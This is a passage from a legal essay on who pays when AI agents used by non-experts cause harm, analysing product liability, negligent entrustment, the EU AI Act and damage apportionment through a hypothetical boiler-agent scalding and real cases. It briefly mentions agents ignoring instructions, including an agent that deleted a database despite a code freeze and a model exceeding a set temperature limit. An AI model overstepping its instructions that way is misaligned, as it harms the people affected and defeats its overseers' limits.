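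A further presumption is meant for complex cases such as those involving AI. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the tenant's case, it would argue that the agent did not malfunction, because it cut the bills as asked. The tenant would answer that software that saves money by making the taps dangerous is not working properly. If the judge found it unclear whether the agent had malfunctioned, the tenant could fall back on the presumption for complex cases.

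Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. They cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim.

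Many of the agent failures already described would therefore fall outside product liability, even in Europe. Jason Lemkin's deleted database held business records. The medical practice that put its patients' records online breached their privacy but, as far as is known, caused no injury or property damage. The Directive does protect data like Nick Davidov's family photographs, but he got them back from Apple, so he would have had little to claim.

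### Should the user have checked?

Developers usually reply that everybody knows AI systems make mistakes and that careful users check the results. A Munich court recently rejected a version of this argument in *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (LG München I, 2026). Two linked publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, summaries had connected them with scams and "subscription traps", apparently by confusing them with unrelated companies.

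Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might well be able to check, but held that someone who makes a false statement does not escape liability just because readers could have disproved it. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to read every linked page. That reasoning applies even more strongly to agents for non-experts, because an agent saves the landlord very little if an engineer has to approve every setting.

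The precedent is limited because the court granted an interim injunction to protect the companies' reputation and did not apply product liability or award damages. It also rejected some of the publishers' requests and made them pay a fifth of the court fees. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the question as unsettled in Germany. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it survives, because tests found errors in about a tenth of them. He would still welcome pressure on Google to make such errors very rare.

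An earlier judgment of the same court is closer to the landlord's situation. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a copyright case, held the company operating a language model responsible for what the model produced in response to simple prompts, though responsibility can pass to a user who deliberately provokes the result. "Cut the heating costs" is a simple prompt. That judgment is also under appeal.

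In the United States, the insurer Nippon Life is testing the same reply as a third party. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, according to the complaint, she asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, was told that he had, dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to try to reopen the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and brought a new lawsuit when the court refused to reopen the old one. In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million, mainly for interfering with the settlement, abuse of process and practising law without a licence.

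Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sees a tension between this defense and OpenAI's praise of ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, shown by how it trained the model. The motion was still undecided in early October.

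Nippon did not plead a product defect, though Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that it should have. On that view, OpenAI failed by building a system with no fixed boundary between legal information and legal advice. A design claim would avoid the argument about a chatbot's state of mind, but Nippon's loss was mostly legal fees, and American product liability usually compensates physical injury and property damage. Some allowance for user error is also fair, because Dela Torre's own lawyer had told her in writing that the case was closed, a much clearer warning than the landlord received.

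### General-purpose tools, unknown risks and open models

The model company has a stronger defense than user error. It can argue that it sold a general tool that thousands of businesses build on, and that it could not anticipate every use. American law already allows for this argument. The seller of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in fitting it into a finished product and that work made the product unsafe. The seller is not liable merely for supplying a sound part to a customer who uses it badly.

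*Garcia* shows where that protection can end. Judge Conway let the claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model had begun at Google and that Google had supplied specialised computing services suited to the app's needs. A model company that helped the building-software firm connect its agent to boilers would be in a similar position, while one that only sold access on standard terms would be much safer. The argument for protection is weakest when a developer sells a general-purpose agent directly to the public with tools for controlling other equipment, because no other business is there to design the limits.

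A developer may also plead the state of the art, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product. The Directive and the British Act both contain this defence, though member states may exclude it. The English High Court read the defence narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify infected blood. It refused the defence because the general risk of infection was known. AI companies are in much the same position. They cannot predict which command will go wrong, but they have published research on agents that ignore instructions, so the general risk is known.

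Under the Directive, the defence is even weaker for software that the maker continues to update. The maker has to consider what was knowable for as long as the product stays within its control, and it can be liable for failing to supply a safety update. A company that sells an agent by subscription therefore cannot rely for long on what it knew at launch.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because their developers cannot watch how people use them, cannot recall copies and may earn nothing from them. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, that company is liable for defects in the software. This rule makes sense in the landlord's case because the firm could test the model before connecting it to anything. The AI LEAD bill has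 no general exemption for open models, but it would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

These rules work well when a business stands between the open model and the user. If the landlord had instead downloaded a free agent written by a volunteer and connected it to the boiler without help, European victims would have no manufacturer to sue. They could sue only the landlord, and the court would have to decide whether a careful lay person would have tried this.

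### The tenant and the shop

The tenant has a good case that the firm's agent was defective. The firm knew that its customers were landlords and that hot water can burn, and a cheap lock would have prevented the injury. An ordinary person would expect that lock, so the claim does not depend on expert evidence about the tank. The agent would still be defective even though the landlord failed to test the taps, because a firm selling to unskilled landlords should expect that some won't test anything.

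The shop's case is harder to prove. The firm would say that a sound joint should survive water at 75 degrees and that the real defect was in the pipe. The shop would answer that old pipes are common, that the firm marketed its agent for existing buildings, and that the same lock would have prevented the leak. That answer is reasonable, but the shop would need an engineer to support it. A more basic problem is that the law in many places does not compensate the shop's kind of loss.

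| Product liability rules | Tenant's 200,000 pounds | Shop's 50,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Typical US state | Recoverable if the court treats the agent as a product and finds a defect | The same, for damage to stock and fittings |
| EU Directive, if the block were in Dublin and the agent came onto the market after 9 December 2026 | Recoverable if the agent was defective | Not recoverable, because the property was for business use |
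| Consumer Protection Act 1987, Great Britain | Probably recoverable only if the agent came built into a boiler or other physical product | Not recoverable, for the same reason |
| AI LEAD Act, if Congress passed it | Recoverable if the agent was defective | Recoverable, including financial loss |

Both victims would find it harder to hold the model company liable. The firm made the unsafe choice to connect the agent to the hot water without a limit, and the Directive gives a component maker a defence when the fault lies in the design of the finished product. If the firm had instructed the model never to exceed 60 degrees and it had done so anyway, the victims could argue that the model was a defective component too. The model company would reply that anyone building a boiler product should know not to rely on a written instruction, and could cite Lemkin's code freeze as evidence.

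Since the landlord's block is in England and the agent is an online subscription, neither victim can count on strict liability. They would have to sue in negligence and show that a reasonable maker would have fitted the lock. The evidence would be much the same as in a defective design claim, but an English judge would also ask what the firm knew about its customers when it decided to leave the lock out.

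## Judging the deployer: businesses that put agents in unskilled hands

The building-software firm connected a language model to the boiler, did not fix a hot-water limit, and sold the result to landlords who had no engineer. An English judge hearing the tenant's negligence claim would examine those decisions closely, because the firm made them before the landlord typed any instructions.

An employer that has unskilled staff direct an agent chooses the staff, the task and the training. A business whose agent answers the public decides what the agent may promise and when a person takes over.

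### Selling an agent to people who cannot check it

A firm that configures an agent for lay customers writes the agent's standing instructions, picks its tools, and decides which steps need the customer's approval and what is switched on at first login. Default settings matter especially because many customers never change them. The vibe-coded applications that exposed company data were reportedly public by default.

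In England, the firm owes a duty of care to people its agent could foreseeably injure, whether or not they are its customers. Its most likely defence is that the landlord's instruction broke the chain of causation between its work and the scald. Another person's later act can do that, but rarely when a careful firm would have expected the act. A careful firm would expect a landlord to ask a cost-cutting product to cut costs.

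How much care the firm must take depends partly on its market. If it sold only to heating engineers, it could leave more controls open, because its customers would know to check the taps and pipes. British law will require a licence from companies that run driverless vehicles with nobody aboard to take over, but anyone may sell a boiler agent to any customer. A firm that chooses the wider market should expect to pay for the safeguards those customers need. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that businesses hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

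### Negligent entrustment

In American law, negligent entrustment means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or ought to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to someone who cannot drive. The supplier is liable for its own carelessness in supplying it, so the victim does not have to show that the borrower was the supplier's employee.

Under section 308 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, it is negligent to let someone use a thing or carry on an activity that one controls when one knows or should know that they are likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. Section 390 covers anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable physical object, to a person likely to misuse it because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The supplier is liable for the resulting physical harm, even after giving up control of the chattel.

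A subscription agent fits section 308 better. It is hard to call online software a chattel, but the firm controls the service and can cut off a customer at any time. Section 308 is also stricter about knowledge. Under the Restatement's definitions, its "should know" standard may require a firm to find something out, while "reason to know" only requires it to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it already has. A firm that never asks whether its customers have an engineer is therefore more exposed to liability under section 308. The AI LEAD bill's rules for deployers do not depend on what the deployer knew about the person using the system.

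American courts disagree about how far sellers must consider the risks of selling to a whole class of buyers. In *Moning v Alfono* (1977), a pellet from a playmate's slingshot had blinded a boy in one eye. The Michigan Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the maker, wholesaler and retailer had been careless to market slingshots directly to children. But in *Soto v Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected an entrustment claim over the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting, because the families had not alleged that the sellers had reason to think this particular buyer was dangerous. The seller in *Delana v CED Sales* (2016) did know enough. A mother had begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell her mentally ill daughter a gun, but it did, and the daughter killed her father.

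A claim based on the landlord's general lack of skill resembles *Moning*, though judges may be less willing to compare adults who run a business to children. The comparison with *Delana* is stronger if the firm learns something about a particular customer. If its logs recorded that the landlord had dismissed three high-temperature alarms in a week, the firm would know that this landlord was not coping, and could switch off the hot-water control remotely.

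An entrustment claim is also weaker for an agent than for a car, because an unskilled driver causes the crash by driving badly, whereas the landlord never operated the boiler. If every customer lacks the skill to use the agent safely, the complaint is about the product's design. The claim is therefore most useful when the deployer had a reason to treat one user differently from the rest.

English law has no separate tort of negligent entrustment, but judges reach similar results through ordinary negligence. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father let his 12-year-old son have a shotgun and told him not to take it off the farm or use it around other children. The boy disobeyed and another child was hurt. The father was liable because he should have expected disobedience and had not taught his son to handle the gun safely around other people. A firm whose terms say "consult an engineer before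 use" is in a similar position if it knows that most customers won't consult one.

### Employers whose staff direct agents

Suppose the landlord is a company and its caretaker gives the agent the instruction. If the caretaker was careless in the course of the job, the company must pay under the ordinary English rule of vicarious liability. It doesn't matter that the agent has no legal duties, because the wrong is the caretaker's.

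An employer cannot easily escape liability by banning the agent. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to use children as helpers. One milkman used a 13-year-old boy anyway and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the milkman was still doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The same is probably true of an employee who uses an unapproved agent to finish assigned work.

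The harder case is an employee who did nothing wrong. English judges hold employees to the standard of their post, even if they are inexperienced. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. The Court of Appeal refused in 1986 to lower the standard for his inexperience, but found that he had met it by asking a senior colleague to check. The colleague was negligent in missing the mistake. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on causation but left this approach to the standard of care in place.

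A caretaker who asks a manager whether the agent may change the boiler settings is in the same position as the junior doctor in *Wilsher*. If the manager says yes without looking, the company is responsible for the manager's mistake. If nobody at the company could give a sensible answer, the company is at fault for how it organised the work. Two of the judges in *Wilsher* suggested that a hospital could be directly liable for failing to provide sufficiently skilled doctors, and the same reasoning applies to a business that gives technical work to an agent and a caretaker.

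The medical practice that built its own patient-records system would be criticized for choosing to give staff without software training a job that involved confidential records, even if they did their best with a coding agent. It could have let them experiment with invented patient records and paid someone to inspect the system before adding real ones.

Htin would make the employer's duty more specific. He argues that a deployer is negligent if it puts a person in charge without designing the job so that they can influence the result, which he calls a "warm body" role. Staff should also practise dealing with failures, as American railway rules require training in the limits of automated train control. A caretaker could learn in an hour to recognise a dangerous tank reading and shut the agent off. But that training would not have revealed the weak pipe joint, so an employer cannot substitute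 it for an engineer.

### When the agent deals with the public

An early Canadian case involved a company's own chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada's staff later refused the refund because the airline's policy did not allow retrospective claims.

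Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's statements were accurate. The airline had not done so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on those statements. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* (2024) gives the damages as 650.88 Canadian dollars and the total as 812.02.

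The airline's better argument was that the customer could have checked the chatbot's answer. Pinsent Masons notes that the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers rejected the argument because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another.

*Moffatt* carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me* explains, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told colleagues that the ruling was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The result is still convincing, because an airline would clearly be responsible for the same mistake on a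 printed leaflet.

Few later decisions involve facts this close to those in *Moffatt*. In May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google's AI Overviews and also refused to excuse the company on the ground that readers could have followed a link, though it was protecting the businesses that the summaries described, not a customer. An American case, *Walters v OpenAI*, went the other way. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the answer. That result is compatible with *Moffatt*, where the customer reasonably trusted the chatbot.

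The same distinction protects a business from customers who trick its agent. In December 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a large Chevrolet for one dollar. No sensible person would have taken that for a real offer. A customer has a much better claim if an agent quotes them 10% off.

An English customer in Moffatt's position might not have to prove carelessness. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement leads someone to make a contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes invents policies would struggle to prove that. English courts can also award damages for physical harm caused by misleading information. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that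 he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty. A hospital should owe patients the same duty when an AI agent does the receptionist's job.

These cases concern statements, but an agent with access to a booking system could have issued Moffatt's refund itself, leaving the airline trying to undo the mistake. Businesses can reduce this risk by setting a spending limit or sending unusual requests to a person, though customers cannot see or set these controls.

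### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act goes further than negligence law by requiring competent supervisors for "high-risk" AI systems before any accident happens. These include many systems used for hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. *Article 26* of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a supervisor who understands an error but isn't allowed to stop the system can do little about it.

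The Act requires no particular qualification and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. But if nobody in a small hotel can judge an agent that ranks job applicants, the hotel will have to train someone, hire someone or stop using the agent. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

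Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Article 14 imposes a matching duty on providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, as Mishcon de Reya notes. The last requirement is weak, because knowing about a bias does not make a tired person resist it.

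None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that a system already in use by the first of these dates is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. It is not obvious how this exception will work for agents whose underlying model changes every few months.

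The postponement would make no difference to a landlord in Dublin, because the heating agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III mentions the supply of heating, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to district heating and cooling by companies that a member state has designated as critical, so a block of flats with its own boiler is not covered.

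The firm might also argue that its agent only optimises costs, but that argument is weaker than it was. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude software used solely for performance or convenience from the Act's definition of a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can scald tenants seems to fall under that exception. It could become high-risk if a manufacturer built it into a gas boiler, because EU law requires independent testing of gas boilers. If it were sold as a separate subscription, it would probably stay outside the high-risk category.

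The remaining duty, to promote "AI literacy", has applied since February 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must now take measures to support the development of their staff's knowledge, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf. The deploying firm's customers act for themselves, so it apparently has no duty under this rule to teach a landlord anything.

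### Purely personal use

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* exempts purely personal use from the deployer's duties, so a homeowner in Dublin who uses an agent to run the family boiler needs no trained supervisor, even if the agent counts as high-risk.

The exclusion is sensible, since few households could comply, but the homeowner can still face a negligence claim under national liability law if hot water scalds a guest or a burst pipe floods the flat below. The provider keeps its duties under the Act, and consumer protection rules still apply.

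The exclusion leaves a gap in the Act's protection. The oversight rules assume that the provider makes supervision possible and the deployer supplies a competent supervisor, but in a private home nobody has to supply one. The provider's design then has to make up for the missing supervisor as well. The exclusion covers only "purely" personal use, so someone who lets out two flats would probably be a deployer, with whatever duties apply to the system, because they are running a small business.

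### Terms that pass responsibility to the user

Deployers commonly try to shift these risks by contract. The firm's terms might say that results can be wrong and the customer must check them. They might also cap the firm's liability, or make the landlord indemnify it against victims' claims. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada similarly relied on the conditions in its tariff, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

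Such terms do not bind the tenant or the shop. Under English statute, no business can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

Between businesses, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a supplier limit its liability for other losses caused by its negligence if it can prove that the term is reasonable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, faulty software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at 100,000 pounds while holding 50 million pounds of insurance, and the English courts found the cap unreasonable. The landlord could make the same argument about a cap equal to a year's subscription.

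Indemnities are more dangerous for the landlord. Two English appeals from the 1980s concerned the same standard term in contracts for hiring an excavator with its driver. The term made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. In *Phillips Products v Hyland*, the driver damaged the customer's own factory, and the Court of Appeal refused to enforce the term, partly because the customer had no control over how the driver worked. In *Thompson v T Lohan*, the driver killed another man, and his widow recovered damages from the hire company. The court let the company reclaim the money from the customer because the Act protects victims and the widow had already been compensated.

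The landlord is in much the same position as the customer who hired an excavator with its own operator. On the reasoning in *Thompson*, the firm could compensate the tenant in full and then recover the 200,000 pounds from the landlord. The landlord's best protection is any lack of clarity in the indemnity clause. English judges expect clear language before they accept that one party agreed to pay for another's negligence, and in *Smith v South Wales Switchgear* (1978) the House of Lords refused to read a general indemnity as covering it. A well-drafted clause could remove this protection.

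Consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, unfair terms do not bind them, and a seller of software cannot exclude its obligation to supply a product of satisfactory quality. In *Green v Petfre* (2021), a man won about 1.7 million pounds on an online blackjack game, and the betting company refused to pay because of a software fault. The High Court ruled that the company's terms did not cover the situation, that the company had not properly brought them to his attention, and that they were unfair.

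| Term in the firm's contract (England) | Against the landlord | Against a homeowner with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for injuries caused by the firm's negligence | Invalid | Invalid |
| Cap on liability for damaged pipes | Valid if reasonable | Not binding if unfair |
| Customer repays what the firm pays to victims | Often valid if the wording clearly covers the firm's own negligence | Probably unfair |
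| Customer must check all results | Some evidence of what the landlord should have done | Weaker evidence, especially if the firm said no expertise was needed |

American courts generally give companies more freedom. They usually enforce online terms, especially between businesses, if the customer had reasonable notice and agreed. They can still reject terms as unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a term that excludes damages for personal injury is presumed unconscionable in a sale of consumer goods, but it is less clear that this presumption covers a software subscription.

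### The building-software firm

The tenant has a strong negligence claim against the firm, because the facts that make the agent look defective also suggest that the firm was careless. The tenant can also point out that the firm kept control of the software throughout.

The firm could have kept the product and protected itself much better by shipping the agent with the hot-water control switched off until a named engineer confirmed an inspection. If the landlord had then invented an engineer to unlock the control, the firm would have a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, and most of the blame would move to the landlord. A tick-box saying "I have consulted a professional" would be much weaker evidence of care, because the firm would know how readily people tick such boxes.

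The shop's claim depends on what the firm should have asked. The firm could not inspect every building, but during setup it could have asked how old the pipes were and kept the temperature down when the customer did not know. An engineer would have to say whether asking this is normal practice. If it is, the firm can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the joint, because its product replaced the person who would have asked.

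The landlord may also claim against the firm for the damaged pipework, but the liability cap will limit that claim. The indemnity matters more because, if it clearly covers the firm's own negligence, the landlord could end up paying for both victims even after a judge had found the firm mainly at fault. The firm may have given the model company a similar indemnity.

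## Dividing the damages: the rules and a worked example

Suppose the tenant sues the landlord, the building-software firm and the model company in England and proves that all three were careless. The tenant still lost only 200,000 pounds, so a judge has to decide how much the tenant can collect from each defendant and what the defendants can then claim from one another.

The division takes five steps:

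1. List the people and companies that are legally liable, and give the agent no share.
2. Compare the victim's own fault with that of all the defendants together, and reduce the award if necessary.
3. Divide the rest among the defendants, according to how blameworthy each was and how much each contributed to the harm.
4. Apply the local rule on whether the victim may collect the whole sum from one defendant.
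5. Work out what the defendants owe each other, under the law and their contracts, and what their insurers will pay.

The court has to assess the victim's fault before dividing liability among the defendants, because the order changes the result. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), a pedestrian walked onto a crossing against a red light, and two careless drivers hit him. The trial judge blamed all three equally and awarded the pedestrian two-thirds of his loss. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that the pedestrian's fault should be weighed against that of the drivers together, which left him with half. The tenant here only turned on a tap, so the award stays at 200,000 pounds.

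### No share for the agent

The agent chose the temperature, so a defendant might ask the court to assign it some of the blame. If the court assigned it 40% of the fault and made each defendant pay only its own percentage, the tenant would be unable to recover 80,000 pounds of the damages, because the agent has no money.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out this argument by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The bill still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

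Those exceptions respond to fears from the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even where it helped to show that someone else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that defendants could still rebut a claim with relevant evidence. Senators then amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

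The statute may change few results. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. A well-advised defendant can also make a similar argument that is still allowed. A landlord in Los Angeles could not say "the agent did it, not me", but could say that no sensible landlord would have expected a cost-cutting product to touch the hot water, and that the firm had left that control open to the agent. Unlike the forbidden argument, this one, if it succeeds, moves the blame to a company that can pay.

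English law has no equivalent statute and hardly needs one, because a judge divides responsibility only among those who are liable to the victim.

### Setting the percentages

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English judge sets each defendant's contribution at whatever is "just and equitable" given its responsibility for the damage. Judges usually consider blame and causation separately. The landlord's instruction started the events that led to the injury, so it counts heavily towards causation, but a lay person who did not foresee the result may deserve little blame. The firm's decision to leave out a temperature lock counts heavily towards both blame and causation, because the lock would have cost very little and prevented the injury.

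No formula converts these judgments into percentages. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car that was going too fast. The trial judge put her share of the blame at 90%, the appeal court at 70% and the UK Supreme Court, by three votes to two, at 50%. Dividing blame in a case involving a language model, a software firm and a landlord is unlikely to be more precise.

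The example below gives the landlord 20%, the firm 30% and the model company 50%. That is a large share for a company that never saw the building and, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, would not usually be liable for downstream harms it could not foresee. So suppose the facts were worse for the model company. The firm had instructed the model never to heat the tank above 60 degrees, and the model company had assured its business customers that the model obeyed such limits, although it had found in its own tests that the model often did not. The firm was careless to rely on that assurance alone, and the landlord had clicked past a plain notice that the agent could change the hot-water temperature.

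A defendant can also be liable without being much to blame. Mishcon de Reya notes that the Taskforce's final statement, published in the summer of 2026, covers non-delegable duties in more detail than the draft did. A person who owes such a duty remains responsible for its performance even after giving the work to someone else. If a court decided that the landlord owed the tenant such a duty, the landlord would be liable to the tenant even if they had chosen the agent carefully. The landlord could then ask the judge to make the companies reimburse them, in full if the landlord was blameless.

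### What the tenant collects if the landlord is insolvent

Under separate liability (American lawyers call it "several" liability), each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. English courts apply the joint rule when two or more wrongdoers cause a single injury that can't be divided, such as a scald. American states differ, and California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but separate liability to pain and suffering.

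Suppose the landlord is insolvent and has no insurance. Under separate liability, the firm pays 60,000 pounds and the model company pays 100,000, so the tenant does not recover the landlord's 40,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant recovers everything, and the two companies split the landlord's 40,000 in the ratio of their own percentages, 30 to 50. The firm pays an extra 15,000, for a total of 75,000, and the model company pays an extra 25,000, for a total of 125,000.

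Suppose the court blames the landlord far more and sets the shares at 60%, 15% and 25%. The table also includes California's mixed rule, assuming that 120,000 of the tenant's loss is economic and 80,000 is for pain and suffering.

| Shares (landlord, firm, model company) | Rule | Firm pays | Model company pays | Tenant recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 50% | Separate | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
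| 20%, 30%, 50% | California's mixture | 69,000 | 115,000 | 184,000 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | Joint and several | 75,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| 60%, 15%, 25% | Separate | 30,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 60%, 15%, 25% | California's mixture | 57,000 | 95,000 | 152,000 |
| 60%, 15%, 25% | Joint and several | 75,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |

Blaming the landlord more makes no difference under joint and several liability, because the companies' shares are still in the ratio of three to five. Under separate liability it costs the tenant another 80,000 pounds, because the victim loses 2,000 pounds for each percentage point of blame that moves from a company to an insolvent user.

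This gives the companies a strong reason to argue that the user was careless, and an insolvent user has little reason to pay a lawyer to resist. Separate liability therefore makes it more important that courts do not overstate what a non-expert could have noticed. It also has the odd result that the shop collects more if the court excuses the landlord. If the court decides that the landlord acted as a careful lay person would and owes the shop nothing, the firm owes 18,750 pounds and the model company 31,250 under either rule, so the shop collects the full 50,000. If the court finds the landlord 20% to blame, the shop collects only 40,000 under separate liability.

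The argument against the joint rule is that it makes a company pay for someone else's fault. In the second split, the firm is 15% responsible and pays 37.5% of the loss. A small firm might go bankrupt, or stop selling to landlords who look short of money. Some American states compromise by applying joint liability only to defendants with a large share of the blame, which in Texas normally means more than half. The Texas rule would not help the tenant in either split, because only the landlord, at 60%, would be above half.

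In England, the joint rule seems right for agents sold to non-experts. The tenant could not have checked the landlord's finances before running a bath, but the firm could have asked for proof of insurance when the landlord signed up.

Under the joint rule, the companies may end up bearing different sums from those in the table. The tenant may collect all 200,000 from the model company, which then has two years to claim contribution from the firm and will get nothing if the firm has failed too. An English judge also has discretion over how to spread the missing share. Contracts can override the split as well. A firm that has agreed to indemnify the model company could bear the whole loss, while the landlord's indemnity to the firm is worthless.

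### Shared causes under the EU Directive

For defective products, EU law favors the victim. Under Article 13 of the new product liability directive, a company's liability to the injured person is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the block were in Dublin and the agent were defective, the landlord would be a third party to the tenant's claim, so the firm would owe the tenant the full 200,000 euros (keeping the same figure) whether the landlord was 20% or 60% to blame.

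If the model was also defective, Article 12 would make the firm and the model company jointly and severally liable. The company that paid could then seek reimbursement under national law, with one exception. If a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product and agrees by contract not to seek reimbursement from that company, the agreement is binding under the Directive. The victim can still sue the small company.

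Under the Directive, however, a court may reduce the company's liability, or refuse compensation altogether, because of the injured person's own fault. If a homeowner in Dublin used the same agent on the family boiler and scalded themselves, the company could raise all the arguments about warnings and settings against them. If they were 60% to blame for a loss of 200,000, they might recover 80,000. A guest scalded by the same tap would recover everything from the company, because the homeowner's mistakes do not reduce a bystander's compensation.

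An English victim who has to sue in negligence gets much the same benefit from the joint rule if they can prove the company was careless.

### *Benavides v Tesla*

No court has yet published a division of damages among a developer, a deployer and an unskilled user of an AI agent. The closest real example comes from a Florida car crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

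McGee hardly contested his own fault. According to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*, which is critical of the verdict, he told police that he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road. He had settled with the victims before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant.

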